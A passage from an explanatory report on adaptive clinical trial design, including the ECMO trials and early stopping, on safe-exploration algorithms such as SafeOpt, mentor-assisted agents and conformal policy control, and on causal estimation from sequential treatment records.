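Brock and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in toxicity with dose may partly reflect trial design, because a trial that raises the dose until patients have toxic reactions will tend to show those reactions at the highest doses. This bias makes the toxicity curves too steep, but it can't explain the flat response curves. Small samples might hide a modest benefit from higher doses, though the same samples were large enough to show the rise in toxicity. In a much larger trial of the checkpoint inhibitor pembrolizumab, about 345 patients received 2 mg per kilogram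 and as many received 10 mg per kilogram, and survival was also very similar. If response levels off, the maximum tolerated dose exposes patients to extra harm without extra benefit. A trial that records only dose-limiting toxicities can't detect this, so Brock and colleagues recommend designs that choose doses by toxicity and response together.

### One infant in the control group

Adaptive trials can also compare treatments. The best-known example tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, on newborns with failing lungs. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues at the University of Michigan published it in 1985. They assigned treatments using the *randomized play-the-winner* rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and each patient gets the treatment that matches the ball drawn. If the patient does well, another ball for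 that treatment goes in. Otherwise, a ball for the other treatment goes in.

The first infant received ECMO and lived. The second received conventional treatment, which by then had a one-in-three chance of being assigned, and died. The next ten infants all received ECMO and lived. The urn rule gave ten consecutive ECMO assignments a probability of only 3 in 13, even if every infant survived.

All eleven infants treated with ECMO survived, which puts the death rate on ECMO below 24% at 95% confidence. The only infant given conventional treatment died, which shows only that the death rate on that treatment was above 5% at the same confidence level. These data alone could not rule out that ECMO was the more dangerous treatment. The case for ECMO rested on older records, because the infants met criteria that had predicted an 80% chance of death.

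A trial in Boston, which O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues published in 1989, showed how unreliable such predictions were. Its doctors randomly split infants evenly between ECMO and conventional treatment until one group had four deaths, then gave everyone the other treatment. Past records suggested that 85% of infants like these would die on conventional treatment, but only four of the ten who received it did. None of the nine randomly assigned to ECMO died. If the treatments had been equally good, all four deaths would have fallen in the conventional group 5.4% of the time. Of the next 20 infants, who all received ECMO, one died.

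The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial settled the question in 1996 with ordinary randomisation of 185 infants. Of the 92 assigned to conventional care, 54 died (59%), compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO (32%). The Michigan doctors had picked the better treatment, but because their trial spared infants conventional care, it produced almost no evidence about how they would fare under it. That evidence had to come from infants in later trials.

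### Trials that stop early

The British trial also stopped recruiting early, on the advice of its monitoring committee, because the benefit was already clear. Stopping then spares patients the worse treatment, but trials are more likely to stop early when chance has exaggerated the benefit. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials that addressed the same 63 questions. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, stopped trials would typically have found a cut of 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and it did not depend on whether a trial had a formal stopping rule.

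Statisticians replied that completed trials are a biased benchmark, because they exclude trials that stopped early when chance inflated their estimates. Suppose a treatment really prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients, and each half of a trial estimates this figure with a standard error of 5. The trial stops halfway if the first half's estimate is above 15.

| Trials | Share of all trials | Average estimate |
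|---|---|---|
| Stopped at half-time | 16% | 17.6 |
| Completed | 84% | 9.3 |
| All, weighted by number of patients | 100% | 10.0 |

The stopped trials greatly overestimate the effect, and the completed ones slightly underestimate it. Pooling all the trials, weighted by size, gives the right answer. Excluding the stopped trials as biased gives 9.3, which is slightly too low.

A reader who has only one stopped trial can't pool it with others. The stopping rule is known, so an analyst can build an interval that allows for it, such as a confidence sequence. Removing the bias across all trials doesn't correct the estimate from a stopped one. Every trial completes its first half, so the estimate from that half is unbiased. The standard unbiased method starts from this estimate, so it leaves the stopped trials' average at 17.6 and lowers the completed trials' average from 9.3 to 8.6, which makes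 the average over all trials exactly 10. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* notes that research on adaptive trials has mostly dealt with hypothesis tests and much less with estimates.

Stopping a trial early for benefit also leaves less evidence about harm. By the rule of three, ending a trial at half its planned size doubles the upper confidence limit on the rate of any side effect that hasn't occurred in it.

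### Remedies in use

The simplest way to avoid a one-infant control group is to give a fixed share of patients the standard treatment. *A Bayesian phase 2 model based adaptive design to optimise antivenom dosing* (Watson, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial planned this way, for a new treatment for Russell's viper bites in Myanmar. One patient in five would get the standard 80 mL, whatever the results so far. The rest would get a dose that starts at 120 mL and that a model updates as the trial goes on. The target is the lower of two doses: the one that restores blood clotting within six hours in 95% of patients, and the one that causes anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in 5%. The fixed share lets doctors compare the final dose with the standard one without relying on the model.

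It leaves the comparison imprecise. In simulated trials of 260 patients, the most that Watson and colleagues considered feasible, about 52 would get the standard dose. If none of them had anaphylaxis, the 95% upper limit on the risk would be 5.6%, above the 5% that the design tolerates. The model gives a more precise estimate by combining data from all doses. In the scenario they thought most likely, it found roughly the right dose after 100 patients, because that dose depended on clotting. It needed more than twice as many to find the dose that causes anaphylaxis in 5% of patients. They conclude that trials concerned with harms this rare need patients in the low hundreds, whereas the antivenom studies they reviewed had a median of 50.

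Another remedy is to weight each patient's outcome by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they were assigned. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, studied this for the play-the-winner rule. The resulting estimate is unbiased but can be impossible as a survival rate. For the twelve Michigan infants, estimated survival on ECMO is 113%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. In simulations with 25 patients, this version had almost no bias in four of six scenarios, a small bias in the other two, and about the same overall error as the ordinary average. A third version averages the unbiased estimate over every order in which the same patients could have arrived. None of these corrections could have made up for the missing control infants. Keeping more randomness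 in the assignment reduces bias at the design stage. In *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, deterministic designs had larger biases than partly randomised ones.

Independent monitoring committees can watch for harm during a trial while the doctors remain unaware of the results. Doctors who know the results may change whom they enrol or how they treat patients, which may in turn change the harm rates. In the viper trial, a safety board would review the data after 50 and 100 patients and advise on changing the targets. GMP Compliance's *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* summarises the US drug regulator's guidance on limiting who learns interim results. For example, if a trial is enlarged after an interim look, the hospitals could learn only that it has not yet reached its enrolment target, since the new number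 might let them work out the results.

Regulators are now trying to agree on common rules. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries, endorsed a draft guideline, E20, in June 2025. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) acknowledges that these designs could speed up drug development without lowering scientific standards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the text that September, and its *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) labels it a non-binding draft, "not for implementation". The FDA's own guidance on adaptive trials dates from 2019. Eglovitch's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026) reports that drug companies broadly welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a conventional one.

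## Experiments with safe exploration

A phase I trial limits harm by starting at a low dose and raising it in small steps. Engineers tune robots and medical devices with similar algorithms that have mathematical guarantees. *Safe exploration* means trying unfamiliar actions while keeping the chance of harm below a set limit. The two-worlds proof shows that an agent cannot do this if it knows nothing about an action it has never taken, so every method needs some knowledge from outside the agent's own data.

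| Approach | What the designer needs beforehand | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding from a safe start | Some safe actions, and a limit on how sharply the outcome changes between similar actions | The chance of ever trying an unsafe action |
| Asking for help | A mentor who acts safely, and the range of policies the mentor might follow | The extra risk compared with the mentor |
| Staying close to a safe policy | Records from a policy with acceptable risk, and the propensities of its actions | The average harm |

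### Expanding from a safe start

The best-known algorithm of the first kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune flying robots and deep brain stimulation. SafeOpt applies when harm means that a measurable quantity falls below a limit. The user supplies a few settings known to be safe and a *Lipschitz constant*, the most the quantity can change per unit of change in the setting.

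Suppose a hospital is looking for the best dose of a sedative for a patient whose blood pressure must stay above 65. It knows that 10 units are safe and that each extra unit lowers the pressure by at most 5 points. After some noisy readings at 10 units, the algorithm is confident that the true pressure at that dose is at least 80. Three more units could lower it by at most 15 points, so every dose up to 13 joins the safe set. Readings at 13 units then show a pressure of at least 74, which extends the safe set to 14.8 units. In general, a new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in it satisfies

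$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the lower confidence bound at $x$, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $d$ is the distance between the settings and $h$ is the safety limit. Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers the settings that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe settings, and it tries whichever is the most uncertain.

A pressure of 67 does no harm but shows that the limit is near, so the algorithm can learn about danger without causing harm. A record of only "harm" or "no harm" gives no such warning. SafeOpt can find only the best setting it can reach safely. If the pressure fell below 65 at 16 units and recovered at 20, the algorithm would never learn about the recovery.

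Beyond the tested doses, safety depends entirely on the Lipschitz constant. If each extra unit could really lower the pressure by 8 points, raising the dose from 10 units to 13 might bring it down from 80 to 56, and no reading at 10 units would have revealed the danger.

### When the safety margin is a rule of thumb

SafeOpt gets its lower bound from Gaussian process regression, which fits a curve to noisy readings and gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every setting $x$. The bound is $\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ is a multiplier. The safety proof requires $\beta$ to be large enough that, with high probability, the true curve stays inside the band $\mu(x)\pm\beta\sigma(x)$ at all settings and at all times.

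Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the usual formulas for $\beta$ often give bands so wide that they can stop the algorithm from exploring at all. As far as the researchers know, every earlier implementation instead used a rule of thumb, such as fixing $\beta$ at 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the safety guarantee.

They tested the bands on 100 random curves, drawing 10,000 data sets from each, with the multiplier set to 2. On average, the true curve went outside the band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. This share varied widely between curves, so a multiplier that works on one problem may fail badly on another. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single curve with three multipliers.

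| Multiplier | Runs that broke the safety limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula with the curve's true norm | 0 |
| Valid formula with the norm set too low, at 2.5 | 1,338 |

The *norm* of a curve roughly measures how large and wiggly it is. The valid multiplier equals the norm plus an allowance for noise. The random curves had a norm of 10, so the valid multiplier was above 10, and the valid band was more than five times as wide as the usual one for the same readings. The Lipschitz constant was correct in these runs, so the failures came from bands that were too narrow.

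The user had accepted a 1% chance of failure, or 100 runs in 10,000. With the true norm, no run failed, so the bound was valid but wider than necessary. Fiedler and colleagues used a newer formula that a computer can evaluate directly and gives narrower bands than the older ones, but it still requires knowing the norm.

### Why the data do not reveal the norm

In these experiments, a curve that is zero everywhere except for one smooth dip of depth 10 has a norm of 10. If none of the readings falls in the dip, the data fit a flat curve with a norm of zero equally well. Readings can therefore give a lower bound on the norm, but not the upper bound that safety requires. In simulations in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), the norm of the fitted curve approached the true norm from below as readings accumulated. An algorithm that used the fitted norm would therefore be overconfident,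 especially at the start.

Guessing high is safer but can slow the search. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, ran SafeOpt on a curve with a norm of 5. With the norm set to 25, the algorithm stayed safe but did not find the best setting in the time allowed. With the norm set to 1, it broke the safety limit. It is also hard to tell whether a guess is high. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no way to derive an upper limit on the norm from what they know about a machine.

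Tokmak and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the norm instead. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random curves that fit the readings so far and picks a value near the top of the range of the curves' norms. In a test on 200 curves, the estimate was too low only twice. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of which were unsafe. At the settings they used, the proof shows with 99% confidence that a whole run has at least an 89% chance of being safe.

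The proof assumes that the true curve's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption amounts to a Bayesian prior. They built the 200 test curves in much the same way as the random ones, so the low error rate is weak evidence about other kinds of curves.

Their algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, because a curve is often roughest where it is unsafe. For example, if a controller multiplies an error by 0.9999 at every step, the error nearly vanishes after 100,000 steps, but with a factor of 1.0001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Local norms let the algorithm explore smooth regions faster. But the example also shows that smooth readings on the safe side can fail to reveal a sharp change just beyond the boundary.

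Fiedler and colleagues remove the norm from the safety check altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. After a reading $y$ at setting $x$, a new setting $x'$ is safe if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

If the blood pressure reading at 10 units is 80 and the error is at most 3 points, doses up to 12.4 units are safe. This is certain if both limits are correct. LoSBO uses the fitted curve only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad fit can slow the search but not cause harm. It explored well in simulations, though there is no proof that it always will.

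Tokmak and colleagues (2025) object that users rarely know the Lipschitz constant or the largest possible error either. Estimating the Lipschitz constant from trials does not help, because those trials would also have to be safe. However, an engineer can sometimes derive the constant from physics or a detailed simulation, which nobody can yet do for the norm.

### Asking for help

Even if a hospital does not know how sharply harm might rise, it may have an experienced doctor whom the program can ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when asking for help is enough to prevent catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never learns how risky an action is.

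Most learning theory aims for a low average number of mistakes per round. That isn't enough when one mistake is final, because small risks add up over many rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the agent's chance of getting through all $T$ rounds with the mentor's. They want the gap to shrink to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of rounds.

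The agent has to apply the mentor's answers to situations that it has not asked about. The paper assumes that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's action, then

$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Like SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant, $L$ limits how fast safety can change, but the agent does not need to know its value.

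The paper proves that even with this assumption, an agent must keep asking the mentor in a substantial share of rounds or, in the worst case, face near-certain catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't learn which is which from the mentor's answers in other sections.

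Suppose there are 10,000 sections, 1,000,000 rounds and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent asks no questions in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and it picks the wrong action in about half of those. A wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, but the agent takes a wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 70,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. An agent with 10,000 well-placed questions would be safe here, but the proof can then use more sections. The proof works for any agent whose share of rounds with questions shrinks towards zero.

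The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The class of rules of the form "operate if the tumour is larger than some size" has a VC dimension of 1. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

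If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question both go to zero. The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might follow and lowers it when the policy disagrees with an answer. It asks at random in a small share of rounds, which limits how often it makes mistakes. It also asks whenever its proposed action has no close precedent among the mentor's answers, which limits how harmful each mistake can be.

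This guarantee limits harm only relative to the mentor. If the mentor would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's risk could also be about 5%. The agent never estimates the harm rate of any action, but the same guarantee holds for every pattern of risk that fits the assumption. Without that assumption, even one disagreement with the mentor could be fatal, and the paper shows that safe learning is then impossible even for some simple classes of policies.

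### Irreversible mistakes and pessimistic agents

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it doesn't have to do anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that also have to earn a reward. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. The agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and it cannot undo the choice.

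Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Others evaluate the agent only in the situations it reaches, so an agent in Hell counts as a success if it does as well as anyone could there. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare total rewards. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven loses nearly all the reward it could have earned.

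The same agent, which asks about unfamiliar situations, also provably does well on this test. Roughly, a wrong turn can lose at most the reward from all $T$ rounds, so the expected loss is at most about $T$ times the total extra risk of a wrong turn. Since that risk goes to zero as $T$ grows, so does the average loss per round. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, which let an agent eventually ask about each one, but the new proof allows infinitely many.

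However, the need for help can fade extremely slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the paper's upper limit on the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Reducing this limit tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds when $n$ is 1 and $10^{22}$ times as many when $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records collected beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions.

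The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do. In the paper's example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on X-rays usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared them only by size would wrongly treat them as alike. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent with a mentor. The agent considers a set of plausible world models and picks the policy that does best under the worst of them, much as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the most alarming theory in its credible set. When the agent's prospects look poor, it can let the mentor decide.

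Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 100% as the designer likes, never cause an event of a chosen kind that has not happened before. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. Despite its pessimism, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. But the proof does not rule out harm that has a precedent. A computer can run the agent only with a very simple class of models, and, as with other Bayesian guarantees, that class must contain the true model.

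### Staying close to a safe policy

Many organisations have neither a Lipschitz constant nor a mentor who can answer at any hour, but they do have records from a policy with acceptable risk. Prinster and colleagues use such records to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one. Their method, conformal policy control, limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If $\pi_0$ is the safe policy and $\pi$ the new one, the hospital deploys

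$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\{\pi(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}.$$

Here $\beta$ limits the ratio between the two policies' probabilities and is unrelated to SafeOpt's multiplier. $\propto$ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small $\beta$ reproduces the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged. An action the safe policy never takes stays forbidden at every $\beta$.

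Suppose the hospital's safe policy gives the newer blood thinner to 5% of patients, chosen at random, and the new policy would give it to 60%. Among 2,000 patients treated under the safe policy, 10 of the 100 on the newer drug came to harm, and so did 95 of the 1,900 on the established one. The hospital will accept an average harm rate of up to 7%.

For each value of $\beta$, the method reweights these records to estimate the harm rate under the limited policy. It also adds one imaginary patient who comes to harm and has the largest weight any patient could have, to account for the unknown outcome of the next patient.

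| Limit $\beta$ | Patients who get the newer drug | Estimated harm rate, with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 6.2% |
| 4.1 | 34% | 7.0% |
| 12 or more | 60% | 8.5% |

The hospital starts with the smallest $\beta$ and raises it until the estimate would exceed 7%, which happens just above 4.1. It stops there, even if the estimate for some larger $\beta$ is below 7%. This reduces the risk of picking a policy whose estimate is too low by chance.

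The hospital can apply the limit without retraining the new program. It accepts every recommendation of the established drug but only about a third of the recommendations of the newer one, and when it rejects a recommendation, it asks the program for another. A language model can work the same way by generating a new answer each time the check rejects one.

The proof gives an upper limit on the average loss. If $\alpha$ is the accepted level, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one record replaces another, then

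$$E[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

For yes-or-no harm, $B$ is 1. With $\alpha$ at 7% and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the average harm rate is at most about 7.9%. The second term may not be small if few patients have taken the risky action. In the example, one more harm among the 100 patients on the newer drug would lower the chosen $\beta$ from 4.1 to 3.2.

### Three tests of the method

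Prinster and colleagues first tested a related method that adjusts a filter instead of a policy. They took medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo that another model had split into single claims, and discarded claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share. If one of five claims is false and the filter removes a true one, the share rises from 20% to 25%. Earlier methods require a loss that only falls as the filter gets stricter. The new method kept the average share of false claims within every limit tested, and it retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

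In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers marked some records as off limits, mostly unusual ones, which such a program tends to choose because its predictions for them are least certain. Conformal policy control kept the share of forbidden choices to the accepted 20%, and the program's predictions still improved. In some cases they became more accurate than those of a program without the limit.

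The third experiment resembled the design of new proteins. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which were infeasible because they broke the rules of the test problem. After each round, the researchers trained the model further on the results. The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80% without control, but stayed near the chosen limit with it, while the quality of the sequences improved. When the researchers allowed somewhat more than 60% of proposals to be infeasible, the model even did slightly better than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

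These experiments show that the method can enforce a limit while an agent keeps changing its own data. They provide weaker evidence about rare or severe harm, because an infeasible sequence wastes only one test, and control improved the search only at limits far above any that a hospital would accept for its patients.

The guarantee also applies only to the average harm rate across all cases. An average of 6.8% could mean 2% for nine-tenths of patients and 50% for the rest, who might all be over 80. The guarantee also averages over the records the hospital might have collected, so an unlucky hospital could choose a policy that exceeds the limit. Prinster and colleagues note that guarantees for particular kinds of cases are possible but need more assumptions or looser bounds.

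Two further conditions may fail in practice. The mix of patients must stay the same, so a hospital that starts to admit frailer people may have to repeat the calibration. The proof also requires exact weights. Once the agent has gone through several policies, these depend on every possible ordering of the past data, and no computer can calculate them for a realistic number of cases. The experiments used a simpler formula that treats all past policies as a single mixture, with the largest possible weight estimated from a sample. The proof does not cover the error from these approximations.

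### Which assumptions can be checked

The hospital can check the main assumption of conformal policy control without harming anyone new. Under the safe policy, 105 of 2,000 patients came to harm, so the 95% upper limit on the policy's average harm rate is about 6.1%, below the accepted 7%. The program's log contains the propensities, as long as doctors do not overrule the program for unrecorded reasons.

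A Lipschitz constant is harder to check because accurate readings at safe doses can prove the assumed limit wrong but cannot rule out a steeper fall at the next dose.

An agent that occasionally asks a mentor what to do, at randomly chosen moments, can estimate how often it would have acted differently from the mentor. It can't tell how dangerous those differences are, because it sees only the mentor's choice and not the risk of that choice. The hospital would need separate evidence that the mentor is safe.

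The method whose assumptions are easiest to check therefore gives the weakest protection against catastrophe. A 7% limit allows an average of 70 harms per 1,000 patients, which may be acceptable for minor bleeding but not for deaths. A limit of one in 10,000 would not solve the problem, because the imaginary harmed patient alone would keep the estimate above that limit until the hospital had at least 10,000 records. For harm that must never happen, the hospital would have to rely on a mentor or on an assumed limit to how fast danger can rise, although its own data cannot fully confirm either.

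## Causal estimates from records of past decisions

Conformal policy control works from the log of a program that recorded how likely it was to choose each action. Hospitals more often have only records of what doctors decided. Most care also involves a series of decisions, each responding to the effects of earlier ones. The records show what happened under the old decisions, but a hospital considering a new policy needs to know what would have happened under different ones.

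### When treatment changes the reasons for treatment

Suppose a hospital gives a blood thinner on arrival to a randomly chosen half of its injured patients. A few days later, doctors look for warning signs of a clot, such as a swollen leg, and decide whether to give a second course. The early treatment cuts the share of patients with warning signs from 60% to 20%. Doctors give the late treatment to 90% of patients with signs and 10% of patients without them. If no one received the late treatment, 40% of patients with signs and 10% of patients without them would come to harm. The late treatment halves both rates, and the early treatment affects harm only through the signs.

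Out of 2,000 patients, 1,000 get the early treatment. The records then look like this:

| | Treated both times | Never treated |
|---|---|---|
| With signs | 180 patients, 36 harms | 60 patients, 24 harms |
| Without signs | 80 patients, 4 harms | 360 patients, 36 harms |
| Total | 260 patients, 40 harms (15.4%) | 420 patients, 60 harms (14.3%) |

Treatment looks slightly harmful because doctors used the signs to decide who got the late treatment. As a result, 69% of the patients treated both times had signs, compared with 14% of those never treated. If the hospital treated everyone both times, 20% would have signs, compared with 60% if it treated nobody.

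The *g-formula*, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in the 1980s, restores the right proportions. For early decision $a_1$, signs $l$ and late decision $a_2$, the harm rate is

$$H(a_1,a_2)=\sum_l P(l\mid a_1)\,P(\text{harm}\mid a_1,l,a_2).$$

Always treating gives a harm rate of 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8%. Never treating gives 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%. Weighting each record by the inverse of its propensities at both steps gives the same answers. The formula also works for rules that depend on the patient's signs. If the hospital treated everyone early but gave the late treatment only to patients with signs, the harm rate would be 12%.

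Epidemiologists call this pattern treatment–confounder feedback. A *confounder* influences both the treatment and the outcome, and here earlier treatment changes the confounder for later treatment. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's CD4 immune cell count predicted both whether they would get the drug and whether they would survive, and earlier doses had already changed the count.

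### Why comparing similar patients also fails

Comparing only patients with the same signs makes treatment look helpful but underestimates its benefit. Among patients with signs, the harm rate is 20% for those treated both times and 40% for those never treated. Among patients without signs, the rates are 5% and 10%. Since 40% of all patients have signs, the weighted averages are 11% and 22%. The estimated benefit is therefore 11 percentage points, while the true benefit is 20.

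The comparison misses the early treatment's whole benefit. The early treatment works by preventing the signs, so among patients with the same signs and the same late treatment, those who had it do no better than those who didn't. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that holding fixed a confounder that an earlier treatment affects blocks part of that treatment's effect. Holding it fixed can also make an effect appear where none exists.

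Suppose that neither treatment affects harm, which depends only on whether a patient is frail. Half the patients are frail, but nobody records which ones. Harm comes to 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others. Without the early treatment, 90% of frail patients and 30% of the others develop signs; with it, 36% and 4% do. A patient who develops signs despite the early treatment is therefore very likely to be frail. Among patients with signs, the harm rate is 37% with the early treatment and 32.5% without it. Among those without signs, the rate is 22% with the early treatment and 13.75% without it. The early treatment looks harmful in both groups, though it has no effect on harm. The g-formula correctly gives a harm rate of 25% with or without the early treatment.

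In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) apply all of these methods to an invented group of 15,000 people. In the raw records, the risk is 51% for people exposed to the treatment both times and 39% for those never exposed. Comparing people with the same intermediate condition gives 59% for both. The true risks, which the g-formula recovers, are 48% with exposure both times and 66% with none. Depending on the method, an analyst could therefore conclude from the same records that the treatment is harmful, has no effect or is beneficial.

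### The assumptions, and how overlap decays

The g-formula requires that no unrecorded cause of the decisions also affects harm. More precisely, among patients with the same recorded history at each decision, those who get the treatment and those who don't must have the same prospects on average, apart from the treatment's effect. In the last example, frailty was unrecorded but did not bias the estimate because doctors looked only at the signs. If they had also treated frail patients more often, the g-formula's estimate of the treatment's effect would have included the effects of frailty. When a program makes the decisions, logs everything it uses and is never overruled, the condition holds by design.

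The other main requirement is overlap at every step, which means that each decision in the sequence under study must have had some chance of occurring, given everything that had happened to the patient by then. Even with overlap, the number of matching records falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If doctors made each of ten treatment decisions by tossing a fair coin, only about one record in 1,024 would follow any given sequence. Showing with 95% confidence that a sequence harms at most 5% of patients would take about 60 matching records, all without harm, and so about 60,000 patients.

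Overlap decays more slowly for policies that resemble the old one. If doctors treat 90% of patients at each of ten steps, 35% of the records match "always treat", but only one in ten billion matches "never treat". In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues simulated sepsis care in which doctors took the best action 85% of the time after the first step. At that rate, about a fifth of records would still match the best policy after ten steps, but they found that overlap became a problem beyond ten steps.

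Analysts can learn more from a small number of records by assuming that different sequences of decisions have related harm rates. Six yes-or-no decisions give 64 possible sequences, each with its own harm rate. A *marginal structural model* replaces these rates with a simple formula, such as one in which every treatment lowers the risk by the same amount. Analysts then have to estimate only two numbers, however many decisions there are. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's example, this formula gives a risk of 57% for people treated once, whether early or late, but the true risks are 52% for those treated only early and 62% for those treated only late.

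### Bounds when doctors know more than the records

Doctors often act on things they notice in a patient but don't record. Harm rates then can't be identified from the records alone, but an analyst who can bound the influence of the hidden information can still calculate a range for them. Namkoong and colleagues assume that, among patients with the same recorded history, hidden information multiplies the odds of treatment by at most a number $\Gamma$. A value of 1 means that it has no influence.

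Suppose doctors treat half the patients once, and 10% of those treated come to harm. If $\Gamma$ is 2, the other half's odds of harm under treatment would have been between half and double those of the treated patients. Their harm rate would then have been between 5.3% and 18.2%, so treating everyone would harm between 7.6% and 14.1% of all patients. Collecting data on more patients would not narrow this range.

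The range can widen very quickly over a series of decisions. In an example adapted from Namkoong and colleagues, half the patients will come to harm whatever the doctors do, and the other half never will. Doctors can partly tell the two groups apart, and at each decision they treat 59% of the first group and 41% of the second, which corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of 2. The true harm rate is 50% under every possible sequence of decisions. After one decision, the recorded harm rate is 59% among treated patients. After ten, it is 97% among patients treated every time and 3% among those never treated. In general, the recorded odds of harm are wrong by a factor of $\Gamma^{T/2}$ after $T$ decisions. A valid bound has to allow for this error, so after ten decisions the range must include 50% even when the recorded harm rate is 97%.

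Tighter bounds require further assumptions about the hidden information. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives the narrowest possible bounds for processes that continue indefinitely, if the influence of the hidden information follows the same pattern throughout. These bounds are hard to compute exactly, so the paper approximates them. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) handles a fixed number of decisions by assuming that the hidden information is new and independent at each one. That assumption might suit a daily shortage of nurses, but not a patient's frailty, which lasts from one decision to the next.

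Sometimes only one decision depends on hidden information, as in the example of antibiotics for sepsis that Namkoong and colleagues give. Doctors may notice unrecorded illnesses when patients arrive, but later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, Namkoong and colleagues' bounds showed that giving antibiotics on arrival was better than withholding them for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which scales every outcome up or down by $\Gamma$, could not rank the two policies once $\Gamma$ exceeded 1.75.

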